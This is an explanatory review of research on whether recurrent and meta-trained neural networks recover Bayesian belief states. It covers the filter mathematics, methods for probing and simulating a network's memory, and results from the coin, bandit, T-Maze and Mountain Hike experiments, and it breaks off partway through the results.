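# Do neural networks with learned memory recover Bayesian belief states?

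## What a belief state is and how a network's memory could hold one

A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything an agent has observed and done so far. The idea comes from control theory and operations research, where engineers wanted rules for machines that must act on partial or noisy information, such as a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. Probability theory gives an exact method for computing the belief state, and no agent with the same information can do better on average than one that computes it and plans from it. Engineers usually train neural networks with memory to collect reward or to predict the next item in a sequence, without giving them this method, and the training objective often contains no belief state. Yet researchers who examine the trained networks often report finding one. The strength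 of this evidence depends on the test used, and the tests differ a good deal.

### Acting without seeing the state of the world

The standard setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. The observation function O(o | s′, a) gives the probability that the agent then receives observation o. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected payoff. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent never sees s. It has only its history, the full sequence of its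 observations and actions. (Without the actions and rewards, what remains is a hidden Markov model, a process whose unseen state changes at random and emits symbols.)

In the tiger problem, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent scores +10 for opening the door with the reward and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which scores −1. When it listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the wrong door otherwise. Once the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger placed at random.

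An agent that keeps its whole history loses no information, but the record grows without limit. *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that this is impractical because the number of possible records grows exponentially, making it hard even to write down what the agent should do in each case. In the tiger problem, twenty rounds of listening can produce over a million different sequences of sounds. The agent can replace any of these sequences with one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left.

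### The Bayesian filter

The rule that keeps this number up to date is the Bayesian filter. Lambrechts, in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a doctoral thesis, credits its recursive form to Ho and Lee in 1964. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. It first predicts, by carrying the old belief forward through the transition probabilities:

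$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

It then weights each state by the probability of the observation in that state, and divides by the total so that the new belief sums to 1:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

Listening does not move the tiger, so in the original problem the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and only the weighting step updates it. The agent starts at 0.5 and hears a sound on the left. The weight for "left" is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 and the weight for "right" is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, so the belief that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.075) = 0.85. A second sound on the left raises it to 0.970. If the third sound comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.85, because one sound on the right cancels one on the left. The belief therefore depends only on the difference between the number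 of sounds on each side, regardless of their order.

If the tiger can switch sides with probability 0.1 before each new sound, the prediction step changes the belief. An agent that is 0.85 confident the tiger is on the left drops to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78 before it hears anything, to allow for the chance that the tiger has moved. A sound on the left then raises the belief to 0.953, less than the 0.970 that the same two sounds produced when the tiger stayed put. The order of the sounds now matters too, because older sounds are weaker evidence of where the tiger is. The sequences left-left-right and right-left-left both end at 0.85 with a stationary tiger, but at about 0.52 and 0.89 with a moving one. This makes the problem much more useful for studying networks, because counting sounds no longer gives the right answer.

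The agent's own actions also affect its belief, through the prediction step. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells in which an agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. Cell 3 is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, while the other cells look identical. An agent that starts with a belief of one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4 moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief in those cells becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736, so it knows much more about its position than it did at the start, even though both observations were the same.

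### Why the belief is enough, and why agents rarely compute it

An agent can plan from its belief alone without losing any expected reward. The expected reward of an action is the average of R(s, a) over the belief, and the belief and the action together determine the probability of each possible next observation. The filter then computes the next belief from the current belief, the action and the observation, without using the earlier history. Two histories that end in the same belief therefore have the same expected future reward under every plan. In effect, the POMDP becomes an ordinary decision problem in which the belief is the state and the agent can see it. Lambrechts attributes this result to Åström (1965).

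The agent needs to know how sure it is, as well as which state is most likely, because the best action can depend on both. Suppose it has one decision left and believes with probability b that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door yields 110b − 100 on average, which is better than the −1 for listening only when b is above 0.9. The tiger is more likely to be on the left after either one or two sounds from that side, but the agent should open the right-hand door only after two. After one sound, b is 0.85 and opening the door loses 6.5 on average. After two, b is 0.970 and opening it gains about 6.7.

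Exact filtering requires T and O, which a learning agent does not have. It is also generally intractable when the set of states is large or continuous, according to Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. The belief has one entry for every state of the world, and a world described by thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. The prediction step must generally sum over all of them to compute each new entry. Engineers often use particle filters instead, which represent the belief by a set of sampled states, but Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, consider even these too demanding for much of the embedded hardware in robots.

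The update requires a model of the world, but the agent need not hold that model explicitly. When a reader of *The Bayesian Agent* objected that the formula uses quantities the agent has no access to, its author replied that a designer can build them into the update rule, much as the designers of a Mars rover build in Martian gravity. Training might do the same for a neural network by adjusting its weights until the update rule suits the world it was trained in.

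### The same form as a recurrent network

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next. Papers usually call this vector the network's "hidden state", which invites confusion with the state of the world that the agent cannot see; "memory state" is safer. At each step the network computes a new memory state from the old one and the latest input, and an output layer turns the memory state into an action, a prediction or an estimate of value. The LSTM and the GRU, two common types, differ in how they decide what to keep and what to overwrite. Lambrechts and colleagues set the network's update beside the filter's:

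$$h_t = u_\theta(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad\qquad b_t = f(b_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here h is the memory state, u is the network's update rule and θ denotes the weights that training adjusts. The filter f could serve as u. If the network must produce good outputs at every later step, and the belief is sufficient for that, then training could plausibly arrive at an approximation of f.

This form makes it plausible that a network's memory holds a belief, but doesn't establish it, because every memory that an agent updates step by step has the same form. Sinha and Mahajan call such a memory an "agent state". Their examples include the belief, a window holding the last few observations and actions, and a machine with a small fixed number of settings. A network that does hold a belief could also encode it in different ways. It could store probabilities, their logarithms (the encoding that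 matters in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026)), or some mixture spread across hundreds of units.

### Memories that hold less than the belief, or more

Any function of the history is a statistic. It is sufficient for a given purpose if the rest of the history adds nothing useful for that purpose, and minimal if it also contains nothing unnecessary. The purpose must be specified because the belief is the minimal sufficient statistic for inferring the state of the world, and an agent may not need to know the whole state.

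In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) call a memory an "information state" if it determines the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of its own next value. Sinha and Mahajan show that an agent with such a memory can act optimally. The belief meets both conditions, as do simpler memories for some problems, but a fixed window of recent observations generally does not.

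An agent can sometimes act optimally with less than the full belief. Suppose the tiger is either old or young, and its age affects neither the sounds nor the rewards. The full belief covers four states of the world, but an optimal agent can ignore age. Even in the original problem, an agent can act optimally without tracking probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues solved it for an agent that plays indefinitely and found that the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two sounds, then open the other door. If both sides start out equally likely, the agent needs only a counter with five settings, from two ahead on the left to two ahead on the right. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent must wait for a lead of five, and the counter needs eleven settings. For other starting beliefs, the same kind of controller groups an interval of beliefs into one setting.

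A memory can also be sufficient while holding more than the belief state. The extreme case is a memory that stores the entire raw history. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) gives the example of a coin with unknown bias. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads support the same prediction, so a Bayesian predictor ends in the same state after either. A trained network might end in two different memory states, because ordinary training doesn't reward it for merging them.

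Both possibilities make it harder to find beliefs in a network's memory. One network may play perfectly without storing the full belief, while another may store it only implicitly, as a record of sounds from which the belief could be calculated.

### Five claims

"The network recovers the belief state" can stand for any of these claims, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The memory state contains the information in the belief.
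2. A simple probe can read the belief from the memory state.
3. The network and the Bayesian filter can simulate each other.
4. The memory state changes from step to step as the belief does.
5. The network's behaviour depends on the belief it holds.

To test whether the information is present, an experimenter can estimate the mutual information between the memory state and the belief, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Lambrechts and colleagues use this measure, which in theory detects any kind of dependency. But because the belief is a function of the history, a memory that merely recorded every sound would get the highest possible score without doing any filtering. Large untrained recurrent networks tend to record their history in this way, which Mikulik and colleagues call a reservoir effect. A trained network's score therefore means little unless the experimenter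 compares it with the same network's score before training.

A probe is a small model that an experimenter fits after training to predict some quantity from the network's activity. The usual choice is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activity, adds a constant and sometimes passes the result through a fixed curve. The experimenter fits it on some histories and checks it on others. The probe must be simple. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that an arbitrarily powerful probe just measures mutual information, which would make this test the same as the previous one. If a simple probe succeeds, that suggests the network has already done most of the computing. If it fails, the reason is less clear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that low accuracy may mean either that the information is missing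 or that the probe is too weak.

If the tiger stays put, the correct belief is an S-shaped function of the lead of left sounds over right. When a memory stores only this lead, a linear probe will get the belief slightly wrong, while a probe with the matching S-shaped curve at its output will get it exactly right. But the curved probe also succeeds when the memory is just a list of the sounds, +1 for each left and −1 for each right, because it can add up the list itself. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the network computed the belief. If the tiger moves, the correct belief is no longer a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of the sounds, so the probe can't recover it exactly unless the network has done part of the computation. A high score is more informative in tasks like this.

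The two-way simulation test compares the network and the filter as two machines that read the same inputs. Mikulik and colleagues take the exact definition from computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if some map from N's states to M's states turns every run of N into a valid run of M on the same inputs and preserves each state's output. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent. Real networks never match exactly, so the researchers feed sample sequences to both machines, fit the map with a small neural network and measure two errors, one between translated states and actual states and one between outputs. The output check goes beyond ordinary probing because the network's own output layer has to produce the right answer from a memory state translated from a belief.

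A network facing the stationary tiger may store left-left-right and right-left-left as different memory states, even though both sequences lead to the belief 0.85. A map from network to filter can send both memory states to 0.85, but a map from filter to network fails because it would have to send 0.85 to both memory states. Failure in only the second direction suggests that the network's memory contains the belief plus extra information.

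In the exact definition, the condition on runs already covers the dynamics. The approximate version is looser, because the experimenter fits the map only to states that the machines happened to visit, and a flexible map can match those states to the right beliefs even if the network updates its memory by the wrong rule. A more direct test examines the update rule, including on inputs chosen to expose differences, such as silence. If the tiger moves and the agent hears nothing, the correct belief drifts from 0.85 to 0.78 to 0.724 and on towards 0.5, losing a fifth of its distance from 0.5 at each step. If the tiger stays put, the belief should not change. Researchers can therefore look for fixed points, memory states that the update rule leaves unchanged in the absence of input. *Memory systems*, a chapter of *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes an analysis of this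 kind for a network trained to predict reward. A network that filters correctly should have one resting belief for the moving tiger, and a separate one for each lead it can store when the tiger is stationary.

None of this establishes that the network uses the belief. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early probing work largely assumed such use, but a memory state can contain information that later computation never uses. To test this, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. For example, suppose a network has heard one sound on the left and is about to listen again. If the experimenter edits its memory state to raise the stored belief from 0.85 to 0.97, the network should now open the right-hand door. Changing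 the belief to 0.03 should make it open the left-hand door.

The behaviour has to change as expected, because damaging a network's memory will worsen its performance whatever the memory held. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance, where interfering with a component changes behaviour somehow, from causal role, where behaviour changes in the way a specific account of the component predicts. Testing for a causal role requires a task in which the correct response to any edited belief is known exactly, which is why *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model with only three states. It also requires a control, in case the disturbance alone is responsible for the change. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) therefore compares the effect of an injected belief with that of a random vector. It also helps to edit the same part of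 the activity that the probe reads, as *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) does by swapping one small subspace between sequences. Otherwise, the belief that the probe reads and the one that influences behaviour could be different.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. A probe could read the count accurately from late activity, but swapping that activity had no effect on the answer. Swapping earlier activity changed the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from it. The five claims therefore don't form a strict sequence in which each requires the one before. A network might depend heavily on a belief that the chosen probe fails to find, and an experimenter who relied only on the probe would report that the network had no such belief.

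## Networks trained across many prediction and bandit tasks

To compare a network's memory with the correct belief, an experimenter needs a task in which that belief is easy to calculate. Predicting the flips of an unfamiliar coin is about the simplest such task. At the start of each episode, the experimenter picks a coin with a random bias, and the network gives a probability of heads before each flip. After 20 flips, the experimenter resets the network's memory and picks a new coin. Training one network with memory on many tasks from the same distribution is called meta-training. The weights change only gradually, over millions of flips, so the network has to store anything it learns about a particular coin in its memory state.

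The state in this task is the coin's bias, and the belief state is a probability distribution over possible biases. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such problems as POMDPs whose unseen state includes the identity of the current task. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) starts from the same description and proposes that the memory activity of agents in bandit and gridworld tasks acts as a belief state. The coin's bias, like the tiger's position, stays fixed throughout an episode, which limits what coin experiments can prove.

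### Why training on prediction leads to Bayesian answers

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a report from DeepMind, explained why a network trained this way should end up making the same predictions as a Bayesian. Let θ be the unknown feature of the task, such as the coin's bias, and let p(θ) be the distribution from which the experimenter draws it. The network assigns probability π(x_t | x_{<t}) to the next observation, given the earlier ones. Its loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Training on sampled tasks therefore estimates, and tries to reduce, the average

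$$L(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:t} \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta)}\big[-\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big].$$

The network doesn't see θ, so it must give the same prediction after the same history whatever the coin. We can therefore group the terms by history:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{x_{<t}} p(x_{<t}) \sum_{x_t} \left[\int p(x_t \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, d\theta\right] \big(-\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

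The expression in square brackets averages the predictions of all possible coins, weighting each coin by its posterior probability given the history. This average is the posterior predictive distribution, p(x_t | x_{<t}). For any one history, the average loss is the entropy of this distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it to π. The network can't change the entropy. The divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives the posterior predictive after every history that can occur.

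Suppose the experimenter trains a network on 60,000 coins, with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. About 5,000 of them will start with heads-tails-heads, and about 3,000 of those will land heads on the next flip. A network that answers 0.6 after this history has the lowest average loss. Answering 2/3, the share of heads so far, gives a slightly higher loss. Nobody has to give the network Bayes' rule, because the sampling already weights the biases. Coins that favour heads are more likely to produce heads-tails-heads, so they make up a larger share of the 5,000 than of the original 60,000.

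With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads, after h heads and t tails, is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). The counts are therefore a sufficient statistic, and a Bayesian predictor can store just these two numbers and add one to the appropriate count after each flip. After twenty flips, only 21 combinations of counts are possible.

A similar argument covers bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. The network is trained to maximise average reward over bandits drawn from the prior, and the Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the one with the highest average. That policy sometimes pulls an arm that looks slightly worse, because learning more about it could increase later rewards.

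The theory requires a network with enough capacity to represent the optimal predictions and a training process that finds them. Mikulik and colleagues tested the effect of limited memory by training networks that could see only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. On some tasks, a window as long as the whole episode recovered nearly all of the lost performance, while on others performance levelled off as the window grew.

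The answer is also optimal only for the training distribution. If the training coins' biases come from a Beta(1, 5) distribution, so that most coins favour tails, the optimal probability of heads after heads-tails-heads is 0.33, compared with 0.6 for uniformly distributed biases. A network trained on those coins will underestimate the probability of heads when tested on coins from the uniform distribution. Even within the training distribution, a mistake after a very rare history adds almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to correct it.

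None of this determines how the network's memory works. Two networks that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if one stores two counts and the other stores every flip in order. Ortega and colleagues nevertheless expected meta-trained networks to track sufficient statistics in their memory, but whether real networks do so is an empirical question. They also recognised that training doesn't force the memory to be minimal.

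### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues, a DeepMind team that included Ortega, tested the theory in 2020 by training separate networks on each of 14 task distributions. Ten were prediction tasks: three with coins, three with a three-sided die, two with Gaussian numbers of unknown mean, and two with exponentially distributed numbers of unknown rate. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose payoffs and two with Gaussian payoffs. Every episode lasted 20 steps.

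The researchers chose these tasks because they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. In the prediction tasks, an optimal predictor needs only a few running totals. In the bandit tasks, an optimal agent keeps separate totals for each arm and converts them into a Gittins index, a score that includes the value of what the agent might learn from pulling that arm. It then pulls the arm with the higher index.

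Each network had an LSTM layer between an input layer and an output layer. The layers had 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, so the memory states contained 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits. The Bayesian agents' states contained two to four. Three units would in principle have been enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks trained more slowly and less reliably. The researchers trained ten networks per task, for 10 million steps on prediction and 100 million on bandits.

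The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents. In the uniform coin task, the total divergence between the networks' predictions and the agents' over an episode fell from 3.178 before training to 0.006 afterwards. For predictions near 0.5, this is a typical error of about one percentage point. In the equivalent bandit task, the gap in reward fell from 0.109 to 0.005, apparently measured per pull. The ten training runs differed at first but approached the Bayesian solution in much the same way. Networks trained on 20-step episodes still behaved sensibly in 30-step episodes.

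This confirms the theory on simple problems, but a NeurIPS reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues thought the result unsurprising, because training should find the best policy if the network can represent it and the feedback is highest for it. The same reviewer was more struck by how many training runs the networks needed to fit "very simple functions". Another reviewer asked what alternative the experiment could have ruled out. The behavioural results don't really answer that, because a network that stored every flip and one that stored only the counts could behave identically.

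### Translating between network and Bayesian states

The two-way simulation test was the researchers' way of looking past behaviour. The approximate version they used has several steps.

The researchers ran a network and a Bayesian agent on the same inputs. In the bandit tasks, the trained network chose the arms, and the Bayesian agent received the same choices and rewards. They then compressed the network's memory with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the memory states vary most. They kept as many directions as there were numbers in the Bayesian state and rescaled each to a variance of 1. They then trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to translate one agent's states into the other's. They fitted this map φ on 500 episodes and tested it on 500 others.

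When φ translates states of machine N into states of machine M, the two errors are

$$D_s = \operatorname{mean}\big(\phi(s^N_t) - s^M_t\big)^2, \qquad D_o = d\big(f_N(s^N),\; f_M(\phi(s^N))\big).$$

The state dissimilarity D_s is the average squared difference between the translated states and M's actual states. Because of the rescaling, a map that always output the average state would have a D_s of about 1. In the output dissimilarity D_o, f_N and f_M are the rules that the two machines use to turn states into outputs, and d is the same measure as in the behavioural comparison (the total divergence between predictions, or the difference in reward). The machines are approximately equivalent only if D_s and D_o are both low in both directions.

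The table gives median results for five of the tasks. Each cell shows the value before training, then the value after. "Network to Bayes" means that φ translates the network's memory into a Bayesian state, and "Bayes to network" means the reverse. Outputs in the prediction tasks and the bandits are not comparable because they use different units.

| Task | Behaviour gap | Network to Bayes: state | Network to Bayes: output | Bayes to network: state | Bayes to network: output |
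|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform prior | 3.178 → 0.006 | 0.343 → 0.031 | 0.162 → 0.0006 | 0.209 → 0.015 | 0.152 → 0.030 |
| Coin, mostly tails | 6.079 → 0.001 | 0.445 → 0.023 | 0.419 → 0.0002 | 0.326 → 0.010 | 0.289 → 0.156 |
| Gaussian prediction, low noise | 25.304 → 0.030 | 0.214 → 0.011 | 4.567 → 0.013 | 0.015 → 0.006 | 1.277 → 0.746 |
| Win-or-lose bandit, uniform prior | 0.109 → 0.005 | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.061 → 0.021 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
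| Gaussian bandit, wide prior | 0.415 → 0.010 | 0.061 → 0.038 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.052 → 0.018 | 0.438 → 0.430 |

The map from network states to Bayesian states had little error, and applying the Bayesian output rule to the mapped states gave nearly the same outputs as the network. The main exception was one of the exponential tasks, with a state error of 0.193 and an output error of 0.842.

Translating the Bayesian agent's states into network memory states was much less reliable. In the mostly-tails coin task, the network's own predictions differed from the Bayesian ones by only 0.001 over an episode, but its predictions from translated memory states differed by 0.156. The result was worse in the Gaussian bandit task, where giving the trained network translated memory states made its reward fall short by 0.430, about as much as an untrained network's.

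Mikulik and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian agent simulates the network well but that the reverse does not always hold, so their results support only half of the claim that the two are computationally equivalent. The trained memory contains the information the Bayesian agent needs, but a Bayesian state doesn't always contain enough to reconstruct a memory state the network can use.

### Why only one direction works

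The researchers' explanation is that the networks' memories are not minimal. For example, a network may predict heads with probability 0.6 after both heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads but represent the two sequences with different memory states, because it has not learned that the order of the flips doesn't matter. The Bayesian predictor has one state for both sequences, and no function can map that one state to two different memory states.

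This conjecture by the researchers is plausible, but they don't report a direct comparison of a network's memory after the two sequences, and their results fit the explanation slightly poorly. If the main problem were that one Bayesian state corresponded to several memory states, the state error from Bayes to network should be high, but for the trained networks it was mostly low. In the mostly-tails coin task, for example, it was 0.010, while the output error was 0.156.

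The compression step may account for this. Running the network from a translated state required all 64 or 512 numbers, but the map supplied only two to four components, so the researchers set the remaining components to their averages. Those components held only 3% to 12% of the variation in the trained networks' memories, and the state error ignored them, but the output layer may depend on them heavily. They could hold the extra information about order that the researchers suspected. But a memory that stored only the counts could also fail this way if the counts lay along a curved surface, because a few straight directions can't describe a curve exactly. The translated state would then be slightly off the surface, where the network had never had to produce sensible outputs.

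The original experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but later evidence favours the extra-information explanation. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more varied tasks. Recurrent layers still had high state error when mapping from Bayesian states to network states, while a narrow layer trained to predict came much closer to the Bayesian state.

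A NeurIPS reviewer worried that the failed translation might mean a network had picked up accidental regularities in its training data, which could make it behave differently from a Bayesian on unfamiliar tasks. Running the same tasks for ten extra steps doesn't test this, because the coins and bandits still come from the training distribution. A non-minimal memory is harmless if the network always treats equivalent histories alike, but nothing guarantees that it will do so outside its training range.

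### What untrained networks already contain

Untrained bandit networks had random weights and had learned nothing about bandits, yet their states also translated into Bayesian states with little error. This makes it harder to infer a belief from a successful translation. In the uniform win-or-lose bandit, the state error from network to Bayes was 0.036 before training and 0.023 after. In the other win-or-lose bandit, it was 0.028 before and 0.040 after, so the untrained networks scored better.

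In the uniform task, an untrained network earned 0.109 less reward than the Bayes-optimal agent. When the researchers translated the network's memory into Bayesian states and let the Bayesian rule choose, the reward differed from the network's own by 0.114. This output error is close to the 0.109 gap, so the Bayesian rule apparently earned about as much from the translated random memory as from its own totals. The two figures are similarly close in all four bandit tasks.

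Mikulik and colleagues suspected the reservoir effect. At each step, a recurrent network with random weights mixes the new input into its memory state. If the memory has enough dimensions, different histories are very likely to leave it in different states, so the state works as a scrambled record of everything the network has received. The map φ can then learn to unscramble the record and add up the wins and losses, in which case the inference happens in φ rather than in the network.

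For this reason, a reviewer couldn't tell how much of the structural result was due to the three hidden layers of the map φ itself, and suggested running the same analysis on an agent that remembered only its last few observations. The published appendix includes agents with short memories but compares only their performance. The comparison with untrained networks is the more useful control, and its results differ between tasks. In the uniform coin task, training cut the state error from 0.343 to 0.031, so it clearly made the counts easier to recover. In the bandits, where the memory was eight times as large, the state error alone gives little or no evidence that training created a belief. The agreement between the trained network's choices and those of the Bayesian rule is better evidence there.

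The choice of tasks makes the problem worse because the state of the world never changed during an episode in any of the 14. As with the stationary tiger, the map could therefore recover the belief just by adding up stored inputs.

Any study that relies only on probes has to compare the probe's accuracy before and after training to show what the network learned. If a probe reads the belief with 95% accuracy after training but the same probe reached 94% before, the result is weak evidence that training produced the belief representation.

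Researchers have found similar problems well beyond recurrent networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports training a simple probe on the activity of a language model with random weights as it processed 300 sentences from film reviews. The probe could still predict to some extent whether a review was positive, presumably because different words produce different activity even in a random network. The paper recommends testing every such finding against a randomised network of the same design. It describes the hard cases as those where a result is well above chance but no better than the randomised network's, as happened with state error in the bandit tasks. Networks trained on animal-conditioning tasks need the same control,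 because there too a memory of recent events can look like a belief.

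## Recurrent Q-learning agents in mazes and on a noisy mountain

In the coin and bandit tasks, the state of the world stays fixed for a whole episode. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst studied agents that move around, so the belief has to track a state that changes from step to step. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions in a maze and on a mountainside. During training, they measured how much information the memory state shared with the correct belief. The shared information rose along with the agents' reward in every task. When they added variables that had no effect on reward, the memory's information about those variables usually fell.

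### Learning the value of actions

In Q-learning, a network estimates how much reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. In a POMDP the value depends on the whole history η. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and now has the longer history η′. The correct values satisfy

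$$Q(\eta, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\eta', a') \,\big].$$

Training repeatedly moves the network's estimate of the left side towards the right side, using the reward the agent received and an older copy of the network to estimate the next value. During training, the agents in this study chose the action with the highest estimate 80% of the time and a random action otherwise.

This procedure doesn't explicitly use beliefs or states of the world. But the belief is sufficient for planning, so a network that stored it would have all the information it needs, and often more than it needs to choose well. An agent may know that it should keep walking right without knowing how far away the reward is, although the value of walking right depends on that distance.

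### The maze and the mountain

The T-Maze is a corridor that ends in a junction, with treasure either above or below the junction. The agent's first observation shows which side the treasure is on. After that, every square of the corridor looks the same until the agent reaches the junction. The reward is 4 for finding the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall or taking the wrong turn. With γ = 0.98 and a corridor of length 50, the best possible return is 4 × 0.98^50, or about 1.46. An agent that walks straight to the junction but has forgotten the first observation has to guess, and averages about 0.71. In a corridor of length 100, the best possible return is about 0.53.

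In those two mazes, the agent always makes the move it chooses. A third version has a corridor of length 50 and replaces the agent's move with a random one 30% of the time. After 30 attempts to move right, the agent will be about 21 squares along, give or take three, and it can't see which square it is on.

In the Mountain Hike, the agent starts near one corner of a square map and tries to reach a small area around the summit near the opposite corner. It observes only its altitude, with random error. Its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit, which is always negative, so it should reach the target in few moves and keep to the ridges. Each move covers 0.1 units, with a random error of 0.05 in each direction. The trip takes at least about 30 moves, and an agent that tracked its position only from its moves would typically be off by about 0.27 in each direction by then.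 The target has a radius of 0.1, so the agent has to use the altitude readings to correct its estimate of where it is. In a harder version, the agent also starts facing north, south, east or west at random and does not observe which.

The researchers used five types of recurrent cell: the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit (MGU, a simplified GRU), and two "bistable" cells, the BRC and nBRC, designed to hold information for a long time. They trained four networks of each type on each task. Each network had two recurrent layers with a memory size of 32.

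### Measuring information in bits

The researchers' measure of shared information was the mutual information between the memory state h and the belief b, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The definition is

$$I(h; b) = \mathbb{E}_{p(h,b)}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right],$$

which is zero if memory and belief are independent. Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse here. The belief expresses the agent's uncertainty about the world, while mutual information concerns the experimenter's uncertainty about which belief is correct at a randomly chosen moment. A belief can therefore be completely certain and still carry many bits, because it differs from one moment to the next.

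The probabilities in this formula are unknown for a trained network, so the researchers used a neural estimator. They took pairs consisting of a memory state and the correct belief for the same history, then shuffled the beliefs to make mismatched pairs. A second network, F, gives each pair a score, and training tries to make the scores high for true pairs and low for shuffled ones. For any F,

$$I(h; b) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[F(h,b)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{F(h,b)}\big]\Big).$$

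Training F raises the right-hand side, which gets closer to the true mutual information as F gets better at telling the pairs apart. If F misses a relationship, the result is too low. The researchers computed these averages from 10,000 samples, so sampling error can make the estimate too high or too low.

They also needed the correct belief for every history. In the maze they could calculate it exactly with Bayes' rule. On the mountain the possible positions are continuous, so they used a particle filter, whose sampled states are guesses about the agent's position and orientation. After each move, the filter

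1. draws a new set of guesses from the old one, favouring those with higher weights;
2. moves each guess according to the agent's action, with random error;
3. weights each guess by how well it fits the new altitude reading.

Suppose an agent that doesn't know its orientation takes one step forward. The guesses spread into four clusters, one in each compass direction. As more altitude readings arrive, the filter discards the clusters that predicted the wrong altitudes. The filter needs the map and the error rates, which the researchers had but the agents didn't. F then takes the whole set of guesses as input and, by design, ignores their order.

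### Information and reward rise together

Return and mutual information both rose during training in all five tasks. The table shows the correlations Lambrechts and colleagues found between them. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it doesn't assume a straight-line relationship.

| Task | Linear correlation, all cells | Rank correlation, all cells | Linear correlation within each cell type |
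|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| T-Maze, length 50, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.43 to 0.74 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 to 0.67 |

In the deterministic mazes, no network with an estimate below about 5 bits reached the best return. In the maze with random moves, the best networks had estimates of at least 4.5 bits. On the mountain with unknown orientation, return rose sharply as the estimate went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

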